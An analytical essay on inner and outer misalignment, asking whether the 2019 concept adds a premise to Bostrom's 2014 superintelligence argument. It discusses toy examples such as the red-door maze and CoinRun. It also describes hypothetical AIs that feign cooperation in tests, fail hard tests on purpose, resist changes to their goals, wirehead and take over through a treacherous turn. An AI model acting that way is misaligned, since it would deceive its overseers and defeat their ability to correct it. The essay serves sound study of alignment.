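# Inner misalignment and the 2014 superintelligence argument: a new premise or a sharper statement

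## Two ways a trained system can end up with the wrong goal

Inner misalignment occurs when a machine-learning system trained on one objective ends up pursuing another. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, contrast it with outer misalignment, in which the objective itself poorly captures what the developers wanted. Both terms came into common use in 2019. Five years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people would probably pursue goals that conflict with human interests, mainly because people would fail to state the right goal. It is still disputed whether the 2019 idea added something that Bostrom's argument lacked or only stated more precisely what he had already said.

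### What developers choose and what they don't

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Developers instead choose a training objective and a learning algorithm, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The training objective is a formula or procedure that scores what the network does. The learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, runs the network on an example, computes the score, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved it, makes those changes and moves on to the next example.

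In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce, $R$ for the training objective and $D$ for the collection of training situations. Training looks for weights that make the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[\,R(s, \pi_\theta(s))\,]$$

as high as possible. The formula has no term for the network's goal. It contains behaviour, and only behaviour in situations drawn from $D$. If two networks behave alike in all of those situations they get the same score, and the score gives the algorithm no reason to prefer one to the other, however differently they would act elsewhere.

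Today's general-purpose models are trained on more than one such objective. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers usually pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward sometimes comes from people's judgements of the answers and sometimes, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. So part of a chatbot's training objective consists of human raters' judgements, and nobody has written down what those judgements would be in cases the raters never saw.

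Once training stops, the training objective has no further effect, and the weights alone determine what the system does. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about systems that search for actions using an internal objective. If something in those weights works as a goal, it is there because it went along with high scores during training, and it may differ from what was scored. According to Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), the core of the inner problem is that nobody has the formal connection one might expect between the training objective and whatever objective a network learns.

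### The red-door maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy case. Developers train an agent to find its way through mazes, giving it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors are red. A reward of 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would therefore match the original reward throughout training, and an agent that heads for red things would earn the full reward, as would one that heads for doors.

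The developers then put the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent may reliably walk to the blue door, or it may reliably walk to the red objects. In the second case, it still plans routes and avoids dead ends as skillfully as before, but it goes to the wrong place. An agent that bumped into walls in the new mazes would have a more familiar problem, a lack of competence, which Richard Ngo (2022) distinguishes from both kinds of misalignment in *Outer vs inner misalignment*.

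The red-seeking agent is a case of inner misalignment, a gap between the training objective and the goal the trained system actually pursues. The developers wanted the agent to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so. It would have scored poorly in the new mazes if anyone had still been computing the reward. Outer misalignment is a gap one step earlier, between what the developers want and the training objective they use. Suppose the developers want the agent to find the way out of the maze but reward it for reaching any door, forgetting that some doors open onto cupboards. An agent that learns exactly what they rewarded can get a perfect score by going to cupboards, without ever finding the way out.

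The simplest way to tell the two failures apart is by how much reward the agent earns. Under Ngo's starting definition, an agent that competently misbehaves shows an outer failure if it earns high reward under the original reward function and an inner failure if it earns low reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled repeatedly to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. This was an outer failure, because the points were the wrong thing to reward. CoinRun gives an example of inner failure. Agents learned to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level, but when researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Both failures can occur in the same system.

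Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment similar to the 2019 maze thought experiment. They trained small agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for every other move. They then trained some agents again on another object. Finally, they tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and counted which object it reached first over 100 runs per pair.

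The agents chose fairly consistently, even though the training reward did not cover most of these choices. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score to every object. The scores then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and agents still preferred features of the first goal after training on the second.

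On that evidence, an agent of this type might do well in the red-door maze, since it would be more inclined to follow a door's shape than its redness, but the reward would not explain that success. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the kind of image-processing network they used, and they tested only that kind, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. It is also not always clear that their agents chose wrongly. When an agent trained on red crosses must pick between a blue cross and a red ring, there is no right answer. The experiment does support the idea that when a reward is consistent with more than one goal, something else in the training determines which one the agent learns, and the result can look like a stable preference.

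### Where outer ends and inner begins

Researchers do not agree on where to draw the line, and the disagreement is more than a quibble over words. Rohin Shah (2023), in *Pop quiz*, put two stories to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one, developers train an AI system to write changes to a program; human programmers check each change, accept the useful ones, and the system gets a reward for every acceptance. Their checks during training are always correct. After release, the system forces captive humans to spend their days accepting worthless changes. Most of the group called this outer misalignment. The other story adds that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes to win trust until it could take over. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. Yet the longer story is the shorter one with more detail, so the two verdicts can't both be right.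 (They changed their minds quickly once they talked it over, Shah reports.)

His diagnosis depends on the unwritten part of the objective, which could be "how useful the change is, as a programmer judges it" or "whether a programmer clicks accept". The two were equivalent during training but differ in the world of captives, where the failure is inner if the developers trained on the first and outer if they trained on the second. The red-door maze avoids this ambiguity because its reward is a line of code with an obvious value in any maze.

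Researchers disagree about how to classify the maze example. John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argued that a training objective should count as aligned only if good performance in training carries over to use. Training on mazes with only red doors would fail that condition, so the red-seeking agent would be an outer failure on the developers' part. Inner failures would remain only where the algorithm had not fully optimised. Ngo objected in the discussion that training can never match the real world in every respect, so nearly every failure after release would count as outer. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, judges the objective by what it would favour with perfect training and unlimited data. Unlimited data would include blue doors, so the door reward is sound by his standard. He also reserves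 "inner" for systems that search over options using an internal objective, the special case for which the 2019 paper coined the term, and uses another name for the broader failure.

Recent papers describe these failures differently. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats them separately, as "reward hacking" and "goal misgeneralization". *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes a single gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, and counts the choice of data as one source of that gap. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies "inner misalignment" to any case where a trained model falls short of a perfectly specified objective, which would include an ordinary misclassified photograph. That definition is too broad for an argument about conflicting goals, because misclassifying a photograph doesn't involve a goal.

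### A premise, a support or a wording

The argument in *Superintelligence* and its later versions share what can be called the goal-conflict premise, that very capable AI will probably have goals that conflict with human interests. Combined with premises about power, roughly that such an AI could get its way against human opposition, it implies that the outcome may well be disastrous. A wrong goal does not by itself establish the premise. The agent that collects red objects threatens nobody, and further reasoning is needed to show that a mistaken goal would tend to set a very capable system against people. Outer and inner misalignment explain how a system could end up with the mistaken goal.

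The claim that a system may acquire the wrong goal even from the right training objective could relate to Bostrom's argument in three ways. It could be a new premise that the conclusion always needed and the book left out. It could be new support for the old premise. Bostrom gave one reason to expect conflicting goals, and this would be another, which would still apply if people learned to state exactly what they want. Or it could be a clearer wording of the old support. If Bostrom's worry about giving a machine the right goal already covered failures to instil the goal as well as failures to state it, the 2019 vocabulary named one part of that worry without adding a reason for it.

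People who argue over whether the case for AI risk "changed" often mean different things by the word. Four tests help to separate these meanings. The tests can give different results, because a claim can be missing from a book without affecting whether the book's conclusion follows.

- Text: does *Superintelligence* assert that training on the right objective may produce a different goal, or rely on that claim somewhere without asserting it?
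- Removal: does the conclusion still follow once the claim is gone? If it doesn't, the claim is load-bearing, whoever made it first.
- Independence: can inner misalignment occur where the training objective is exactly what the developers wanted, and outer misalignment where the system has faithfully taken up its objective? The answer depends partly on the definitions, since the red-door maze is an example of the former for Hubinger and not for Wentworth.
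- Defeat: suppose someone refutes the older support, say by showing that developers can put what people want into a training objective after all. Does the argument then stand on the newer support alone?

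## 2014: how Bostrom's main argument reaches the conclusion that AI goals will conflict with ours

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, never sets out his argument as a list of premises, so readers have had to do it for him. According to Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the central claim is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion in machine intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Bostrom is vague about what he is arguing and then reconstructs seven premises, three of which concern whether to fund safety work. Four premises are enough to get as far as catastrophe:

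1. Decisive advantage. The first superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field, could become so powerful that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. Bostrom argues for this in chapters 5 and 6.
2. Independence of intelligence and goals. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis and states it in chapter 7, on page 107 of the first edition.
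3. Convergent instrumental reasons. Agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. This is also in chapter 7.
4. Goal conflict. The final goals of the first superintelligence will probably conflict with human interests. Most of the support for this is in chapters 8 and 12.

The conclusion is that unless something prevents it, the outcome may well be human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

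On page 116, Bostrom states the step about goals more weakly. He writes that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals" and would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit. People are made of useful matter and need much more of it to live, so an AI whose goal gave them no weight might take both. But the fact that an AI could easily have such a goal does not establish that it probably will.

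The independence of intelligence and goals can't close that gap, because it only concerns which agents are possible, and a kind superintelligence is as possible as a murderous one. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends Bostrom's thesis and adds that it leaves open how hard it is to give an advanced AI good goals on purpose. The psychologist Steven Pinker took this independence as a reason not to worry. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes him asking why very intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, given that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Convergent reasons are a partial answer, since an AI that doesn't value power for its own sake may still seek it as a means. Whether it would then use that power against people depends on its final goal.

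Other critics reject the independence thesis. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Bostrom of switching between meanings of "intelligence". He needs the word to cover nearly everything people can do with their minds to explain how an AI could acquire skills as different as research and persuasion, but to mean only skill at predicting and planning to make absurd goals believable. The essay argues that an agent able to ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires would be very unlikely to insist on filling the universe with paperclips. Dung replies to a similar objection that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. An AI that wants only paperclips would expect fewer of them if it came to want something else, so it might reason well about ethics and still have no motive to act on its conclusions.

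If Dung is right, an AI can have bad goals at any level of intelligence. To show that bad goals are likely, Bostrom needs a reason to think developers who try to give an AI a good goal will fail.

### Asking for happiness

The obvious objection to Bostrom is that people will build these machines and can choose their goals carefully. John Danaher calls this the careful programming objection in a 2014 commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). It holds that developers can make sure the AI has only final goals compatible with human flourishing and pursues them only in safe ways. Bostrom answers in chapter 8 by describing failures in which the developers nearly succeed but the result is still a catastrophe.

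Danaher compares this with an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, that human values are fragile. Dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted. Yudkowsky argues that, in the same way, a goal that includes nearly everything people value may lead to a future with almost nothing they value.

The main kind of failure in the chapter is perverse instantiation, in which an AI fulfils a stated goal in a way its programmers did not intend. Bostrom's first example is the goal of making people smile. The programmers have jokes in mind, but the AI paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles (p. 120). If they forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them instead. Each amendment rules out one bad method but leaves the AI free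 to look for others.

Bostrom next tries the goal "make us happy", in case the mistake was to ask for an outward sign of happiness. He grants that the programmers can "somehow get the AI to have the goal of making us ...". The AI then implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom says that even this would be relatively inefficient for maximising pleasure, and that a better method would be to copy people's minds into a computer, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record a minute of ecstasy and replay it forever on fast machines. As long as the copies counted as "us", the AI would choose this over the electrodes.

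In the example, the AI has followed its instructions better than the programmers could. The programmers left most of what they care about out of the instructions because they never considered the outcomes in which it would be missing. Danaher attributes this to human habits of thought, which filter out strange options before anyone notices them, a filter that an AI may not have.

A little notation makes the mechanism easier to see. Let $V(x)$ be how good an outcome $x$ is by the programmers' own standards, $U(x)$ the score that their stated goal gives it, and $A$ the set of outcomes the AI is able to bring about. Leaving uncertainty aside, the AI chooses

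$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in A} U(x).$$

This formula does not include $V$. While the AI is weak, $A$ is small, and the outcome in $A$ with the highest $U$ may also be one the programmers like. As the AI grows more capable, $A$ expands to include outcomes that nobody had in mind when writing $U$, and one of those may have the highest $U$.

Bostrom gives an example of this in an excerpt from chapter 8, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. An AI has the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it can only do that by pleasing the sponsor roughly as intended, so it gives helpful answers, has a delightful personality and makes money. It gets better at all of this until it is intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Its goal has not changed, and Bostrom describes the new plan as a way of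 fulfilling the goal "as specified".

Bostrom argues that modest goals are no safer. On pages 123 and 124, he considers an AI that only has to make a million paperclips, and argues that it would not stop once it had made them. Suppose the goal is worth 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The AI has made a million and counted them, but it assigns a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ to having miscounted, so its expected score is $1-\varepsilon$. Making more paperclips, or building a huge computer to check the count, would reduce $\varepsilon$ slightly, and the goal includes no penalty for continuing, so continuing has a higher expected score than stopping. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion. He doesn't think that telling the AI to stop once it is 95% sure solves the problem, because the AI might reach 95% by a method that no person would consider sensible.

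A goal that merely omits people doesn't make an AI hostile to them, but convergent instrumental reasons give the AI a use for the resources they live on. This leads to conflict because the programmers left people out of the goal.

### Writing happiness in code

The happiness example assumes that the programmers can define happiness for a computer. In chapter 8, Bostrom says that this is a difficult problem in itself and puts it off until chapter 12, where he drops the assumption in a section on value loading that begins on page 185.

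Value loading is Bostrom's term for getting chosen values into an AI as its final goals. Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and who thinks of the AI as maximising expected utility. Such an agent gives each possible world $w$ a number $U(w)$, works out how probable each world would be if it took a given action $a$, and chooses the action for which

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\,U(w)$$

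is greatest. The programmer therefore needs a function $U$ that rises in proportion to the amount of happiness in $w$. That is easy to say in English. "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives", Bostrom writes, so the programmer has to define it. Defining it by means of other lofty words, such as enjoyment or human potential, only creates more words to define. The definition has to end in things that a programming language does contain, which Bostrom lists as "mathematical operators and addresses pointing to the contents of individual memory registers". He says that justice, freedom or democracy would raise similar issues.

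In chapter 9, on page 171 of the 2017 paperback, Bostrom considers a case that looks simpler, in which the AI's goal is to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain. Someone would first have to define pleasure and pain, which might require settling long-standing disputes in the philosophy of mind, and then write the definition as code. He warns that "a small error in either the philosophical account or its translation into code" could be catastrophic. The AI might fill the universe with minds without memory, perception or language, because its definition of pleasure required none of these.

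So a developer can go wrong in choosing what to ask for, as with the electrodes, or in turning the request into code, as with the stripped-down minds. Both are failures to specify the goal. In today's terms they are both outer misalignment, if the programmer's code is treated as playing the part that a training objective plays now. (Chapter 12 also considers less direct ways of instilling values, including artificial evolution and reinforcement learning.)

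### What the AI understands and what it wants

Many people who hear about the electrodes object that a superintelligence would know better. Bostrom anticipates this objection and replies, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" (p. 121). But its final goal, he says, is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code, so it would "care about what we meant only instrumentally". For instance, it might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to share their aims until it was too strong for them to interfere, which is one form of what he calls a treacherous turn.

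Readers still disagreed about this passage a decade later. Bostrom grants that a superintelligence may know what its programmers intended, but not that any machine would know this while they were writing the goal. According to *Superintelligence 20* (2015), another set of notes from the reading group, chapter 12 opens with a dilemma about timing. An agent that is still unintelligent might be unable even to represent a value that matters to people, while one that is already superintelligent might resist any attempt to change its motives. The notes add a plausible reason why developers couldn't finish teaching the machine before switching it on, which is that it would need to be running and learning from the world to acquire the concepts.

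Bostrom also assumes, without arguing for it, that the machine will hold the goal its programmers wrote. He speaks of code that "represents this goal" and takes the AI's final goal to be whatever that code represents. He comes close to saying so in the happiness example, where he supposes that the programmers somehow succeed in giving the AI the goal they stated. This is generous to the other side, because he grants the programmers that success and shows that they would fail anyway. But because the example assumes this success, it can't be used to judge how likely a machine is to end up with a goal other than the one in its code.

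At least some readers at the time thought this last step was the easy one. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 20*, a commenter separated three tasks: working out what people want, writing it down formally, and causing the result to be an AI's motivation. Another replied that nearly all the difficulty lay in the first two, and that a fully formal statement would be "99% of the way to machine code". The reply would be reasonable if programmers typed an AI's goal into it, but a neural network has no place for them to do so.

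Philosophers still make a similar assumption about trained systems. Dung argues that in standard reinforcement learning the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal, provided that "goal" just describes patterns in behaviour. As evidence that reward guides behaviour, he cites game-playing systems that exploit flaws in their scoring, like the boat in CoastRunners. These cases do support him, but in each of them the system kept earning reward, and in the red-door maze full reward was consistent with either goal.

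### Davis's objection

Soon after the book came out, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom had misjudged which problems in AI were hard. Davis quotes the sentence about memory registers and compares it to arguments from the 1960s that computers could never be intelligent because all they do is manipulate registers. (He misquotes it slightly, changing "mathematical operators" to "machine operators" and inserting "of moral terms" where Bostrom's example was happiness.) He also points out that Bostrom uses the complexity of computer vision to show how hard it would be to put values into code. Vision is a central problem of AI, and Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence will have solved it. The method that made up for the lack of a built-in term for "face" might well work for "cruelty" too.

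Davis claims that understanding present-day human ethics is "actually one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, and even more to manipulate people as skilfully as Bostrom fears, because a manipulator that seemed to have no morals would be at a great disadvantage. If the machine does understand human morality, Davis sees no obvious technical obstacle to making it follow that morality.

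Davis suggests how to do it. The developers choose a group of admirable people whose biographies the AI has read and who are dead, so that it can't tamper with their opinions. They then tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis offers this as a minimal standard rather than a theory of ethics, and thinks it would be good enough to stop the AI from exterminating or enslaving anyone. He accepts that the rule is useless until an AI has very powerful understanding, but says the same is true of all Bostrom's solutions.

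A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* made a related point about an AI told to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. If the AI can't understand "without killing anyone", the commenter asked, why suppose it can understand "make ten paperclips"? This is a good question about an AI that takes instructions in English, but it is less of a problem for Bostrom's programmer, who has to define one kind of object to count paperclips but would have to define nearly everything to say what "as usual" means.

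Rob Bensinger replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. He argues that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, much as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. This is a sound answer to anyone who thinks good behaviour follows automatically from understanding, but it doesn't fully answer Davis, who wants developers to use the AI's understanding by giving it a rule that refers to that understanding.

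Bensinger's other replies address that proposal more directly and mostly concern timing and trust. If developers write the rule before the AI understands much, they have to rely on their own fallible attempts to define a person and a preference in code. If they wait and ask the AI to work out the details, they can trust its answer only if they have already made it at least partly trustworthy. He adds that it is easier to observe a program's progress on visual puzzles than on ethical questions, on which people disagree, and that an AI with bad ethics may be just as powerful as one with good ethics. He also suspects that the rule about the dead has loopholes that nobody has noticed yet.

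The real dispute is whether a machine will have a usable understanding of human values while people can still decide what it does with that understanding. Davis assumes that it will, and MIRI doubts that anyone knows how to begin. Neither considers that developers might write Davis's rule correctly, train a machine on it early enough, and still get a machine that pursues a different goal. The remark that understanding is not motivation would apply to such a machine too, but it wouldn't explain how the machine acquired its goal.

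Davis had not changed his mind five years later. In *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an August 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he says that an AI with common sense would realise there is no point in turning the world into paperclips. He argues that nobody has to solve ethics so long as machines understand it well enough to avoid doing "spectacularly foolish and evil things". He puts the chance that autonomous AI will be one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than 1%. Asked what might change his view, he mentions several things, including a discovery that certain kinds of AI system inherently turn to the single-minded pursuit of malevolence or "toward their own purposes". He calls this an empirical question and thinks such a discovery wildly unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues published their reasons for thinking that trained systems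 might acquire objectives of their own in the same year.

### A developer who gets the goal right

Suppose Davis is more than right, and a developer writes down a goal that captures everything people care about, including how the AI may pursue it. Suppose also that the rest of Bostrom's argument holds, along with his assumption that the machine holds the goal in its code. The AI could still gain a decisive advantage, and it would still have reasons to acquire resources and resist changes to its goal. But it would use the resources for what people want, and would leave people alone with some of those resources if they wanted that.

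In the earlier notation, the developer has made $U$ rank outcomes in the same order as $V$. (If the agent deals in probabilities, it needs the stronger condition $U = cV + d$ with $c$ positive, so that $U$ and $V$ also rank gambles in the same order.) The outcome with the highest $U$ is then also the one with the highest $V$. Making the AI more powerful adds outcomes to $A$, which can raise the best available $V$ but cannot lower it. The electrodes and the endless recount of paperclips would now get low scores.

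For this developer, the conclusion does not follow, because the premise of goal conflict depended on the developer's mistake. The premises about power, the independence of intelligence and goals, and convergent reasons are as true as before, but none of them gives a reason to expect conflict from a machine with this goal.

This does not refute Bostrom, who doubts that developers will ever be in this position. Coming close to it would not be enough, because the guarantee holds only if $U$ and $V$ agree on every outcome the AI can reach, and a small omission brings back the whole problem. For developers who make such omissions, his argument reaches its conclusion without claiming that training can produce the wrong goal from the right objective. By the removal test, then, the main argument of 2014 does not need that claim. The claim becomes necessary for anyone who concedes that developers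 can specify the goal correctly but still expects a catastrophe. They need a reason to think that the machine will probably hold a different goal from the one it was given, and the independence of intelligence and goals shows only that it could.

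## 2014: passages in the book that come close to inner misalignment

Bostrom's main argument doesn't need the claim that training on the right objective may produce a different goal, and he never states that claim in the book. He also describes reinforcement learning in a way that rules it out. But he comes close to stating it several times, most of all in an endnote about reinforcement learning and in one entry of a summary table.

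### A bad goal that stays hidden

In chapter 8, Bostrom argues that developers cannot make sure a sufficiently intelligent AI is safe by watching it in a closed test environment and releasing it only if it is friendly and cooperative. An AI with unfriendly goals has as much reason to behave well in the test as one with friendly goals, because good behaviour gets it released (p. 117). The unfriendly AI might also hide how quickly it is improving, or fail difficult tests on purpose to avoid causing alarm. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, it stops cooperating once it is so strong that human opposition no longer matters, and reshapes the world to suit its final goals.

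A little probability shows how much the argument can establish. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that the AI has a bad goal, $G$ the hypothesis that it has a good one, and $N$ the observation that it behaved nicely in the test. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B\mid N)}{P(G\mid N)}=\frac{P(N\mid B)}{P(N\mid G)}\times\frac{P(B)}{P(G)}.$$

If both kinds of AI are sure to behave nicely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the test leaves the odds unchanged. Developers should think a bad goal as likely as they did before the test, whether they began by thinking it very likely or gave it one chance in a thousand. (An endnote allows that a watchful developer might catch the AI's first realisation that it ought to hide something, because the AI hasn't yet hidden that realisation.) The treacherous turn removes a way of finding out that a goal is bad, but it gives no reason to expect a bad goal, so the argument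 needs a separate reason to expect one.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence may end up with a bad goal because a good one is hard to build in. On page 116, he says it is "technically a lot easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, and that without a special effort the first superintelligence may have some goal of that kind. In one of his stranger cases, an AI might let its developers shut it down, after malfunctioning in some reassuring way, so that they place more trust in the next system, which it expects them to give a similar utility function (p. 119). This plan also depends on what programmers write, since it works only if that determines the next system's goals.

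Two details in the book anticipate later work. On page 121, the AI pretends to share its programmers' aims partly so that they won't change its goal, which is the motive in what researchers now call deceptive alignment. An endnote credits Yudkowsky with the point that some control measures seem to work in one context and fail catastrophically when the context changes. The red-seeking agent in the maze fails after such a change, but it got its goal from training and hides nothing. Bostrom's AI already has a bad goal when the test begins, and Bostrom doesn't say how training could have produced it.

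### Planning inside a search

In Chapter 10, Bostrom replies to people who would rather build a tool than an agent, and who point out that ordinary software has no ambitions. He answers that for many tasks nobody knows how to write out the solution step by step. In the extreme case, programmers would state a formal criterion of success and leave the software to search for something that meets it (p. 152). He sees two places where trouble could start if the search is powerful enough.

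One problem is that the search may return a result that meets the criterion in a way nobody intended, which is perverse instantiation again. A boxed passage gives real examples. Researchers had an evolutionary program design an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The program produced a circuit that acted as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. When biologists bred flour beetles for small populations, the beetles had fewer offspring and developed more slowly, but they also ate each other more. The circuit and the beetles both met the selection criterion, so any disappointment with them would be a failure of outer alignment.

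The other is how the software searches. Sophisticated software might plan which areas to explore first, what data to collect and how to use its computing power. On page 153, Bostrom imagines it finding a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. In his table of system types, he warns of "secondary, internal search and planning processes" that might find dangerous ways of carrying out the main search. Hubinger and colleagues later worried about a similar arrangement, in which one optimisation process contains another.

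Their inner optimiser, though, is what the search produces, and it chooses by an objective of its own, whereas Bostrom's internal planner helps to run the search. His only example of the planner's internal criterion is a high enough probability of finding, in the time allowed, a solution that meets the user's criterion. The planner is dangerous because it pursues that aim without regard for anything else. If the user's criterion had also covered what the software does while it searches, a planner that followed it faithfully would have left people alone.

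He comes closer to inner misalignment when he suggests a remedy. Because agent-like behaviour might emerge "spontaneously and haphazardly" from a powerful search, he says it may be better to build an agent on purpose and keep its values separate from its beliefs, in a known place where programmers can inspect them (p. 155). This advice makes sense only if programmers would have trouble telling what criterion an accidental agent was using to make choices. He could easily have gone on to say that this criterion might differ from the one they gave the search, but he doesn't.

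### Selecting minds by a test

Chapter 12 covers ways to give an AI values without writing them all out in code. One is evolutionary selection, in which a program generates many candidate minds, scores them with an evaluation function, discards the low scorers and makes new candidates from the rest. The idea is attractive because evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once.

On pages 187 and 188, Bostrom worries that the process will find a solution that satisfies the formal criterion but not people's unstated expectations. He adds that a criterion that captured every dimension of people's goals would avoid this risk, and that finding one is precisely the value-loading problem. So his worry here is outer misalignment, where the criterion is wrong and the process selects whatever does well by it. He doesn't say that a mind can score well while wanting the wrong thing,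 though this would have been a natural place to say it, since the candidates are minds and might have goals of their own.

He is right about the risk as he defines it, because a result that satisfies a criterion matching people's expectations can't disappoint them. But if the program evaluates candidates by running them, it can apply the criterion only to what they do in those runs. Even with a perfect criterion, a candidate could pass every trial while having a different goal, like the red-seeking agent in the maze, and the mismatch would show only after selection. Bostrom does discuss running the candidates. He worries that they might suffer, and in the table at the end of the chapter he warns of a "potentially grave additional danger" in evaluating designs by running them, including designs that don't meet the formal criterion. But he doesn't mention that a candidate could pass with the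 wrong goal.

The book even contains an example of such a mismatch on page 164, where Bostrom remarks, in a discussion of population growth, that people sabotage their own fertility by using birth control. A healthy sex drive may have been enough to make people reproduce as much as they could in the environment where humans evolved, but a more direct desire for children would do much better in the modern one. In today's terms, selection for reproduction produced creatures that want something else, and the difference showed when their surroundings changed. Bostrom uses the point to argue that population growth may eventually return, and he doesn't mention it 23 pages later when he discusses evolving an AI.

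### A learner that wants reward

Of the methods in chapter 12, reinforcement learning matters most for the text test, because today's developers use it. Bostrom describes an agent that gradually builds an evaluation function, which estimates how good it is to be in a given state or take a given action there. A backgammon program, for example, gets better at judging positions as it plays. He grants that one could regard this as a form of learning about value, but says the agent learns only which states and actions are useful for getting reward and acquires no new final values. So far as it has a final goal, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward" (p. 188). He concludes that an agent with a sophisticated enough picture of the world is likely to take control of its own reward signal and set it to the maximum, which he calls wireheading.

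This is the strongest evidence that the book assumes away the gap between the training objective and the trained system's goal, because in this account reward is both. In the red-door maze, Bostrom's agent would want doors or red objects only as a means to reward.

The assumption is easiest to see in a boxed passage where he gives the mathematics. In slightly simpler notation than his, an ideal reinforcement learner at step $k$ picks the action

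$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_k+r_{k+1}+\dots+r_m \mid h,\,a\,\right],$$

where $h$ is everything it has done and perceived so far, $m$ is its last step and each $r$ is a reward. Here the agent does the maximising, and reward is part of the rule by which it chooses. When developers train a neural network, the learning algorithm does the maximising. The algorithm has to use the reward to do this, but the finished network doesn't have to calculate the reward, let alone want it.

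Bostrom's description is more reasonable for an agent that never stops learning, and he says that experience continuously updates the evaluation function. Suppose an agent rates red objects highly because red things have always come with reward. If it keeps learning, it will walk to a red object that isn't a door, receive nothing and lower its rating of red objects. One could then say that it wanted reward all along and had a false belief about how to get it. But if learning stops before the agent sees its first blue door, it may keep walking to red objects however often they bring no reward, and saying that it wants reward no longer explains its behavior.

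An endnote on pages 290 and 291 comes closer to inner misalignment than anything Bostrom says about reinforcement learning in the main text. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in the field, defines reinforcement learning as a type of problem, so any method well suited to solving that problem counts as a reinforcement learning method. Bostrom points out that an agent whose final goal was nothing like reward could still be good at imitating a reward-seeker in many situations, and so could do well at reinforcement learning problems.

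That is very nearly the system that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. But Bostrom mentions it only to limit his claim about wireheading, since a method that produced such an agent might avoid that failure. He doesn't ask what the agent would do instead. He says, without argument, that his remarks in the main text still apply to most of the methods researchers use. But the case for inner misalignment depends on those remarks being wrong for at least some important methods.

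Wireheading is hard to classify as outer or inner. An agent that fixes its reward signal at the maximum gets a perfect score, which suggests an outer failure. Its developers might reply that the objective was good performance and the signal was only a way of reporting it, in which case the failure looks inner. Shah found the same ambiguity in his story about the programmers who accept changes. On either reading, Bostrom's prediction is narrower than the later one about inner misalignment. He expects the agent to want the signal itself, whereas an inner-misaligned system might want any of the many things that correlated with the signal in training.

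### Values that form through experience

On page 189, Bostrom asks how people get their values if it is so hard to give an AI values. His simplified answer is that people start with a few preferences and with dispositions to acquire others through experience. A newly hatched chick similarly comes to want to be near a suitable moving object that it meets on its first day. Its genes dispose it to attach itself to something, and its experience determines what.

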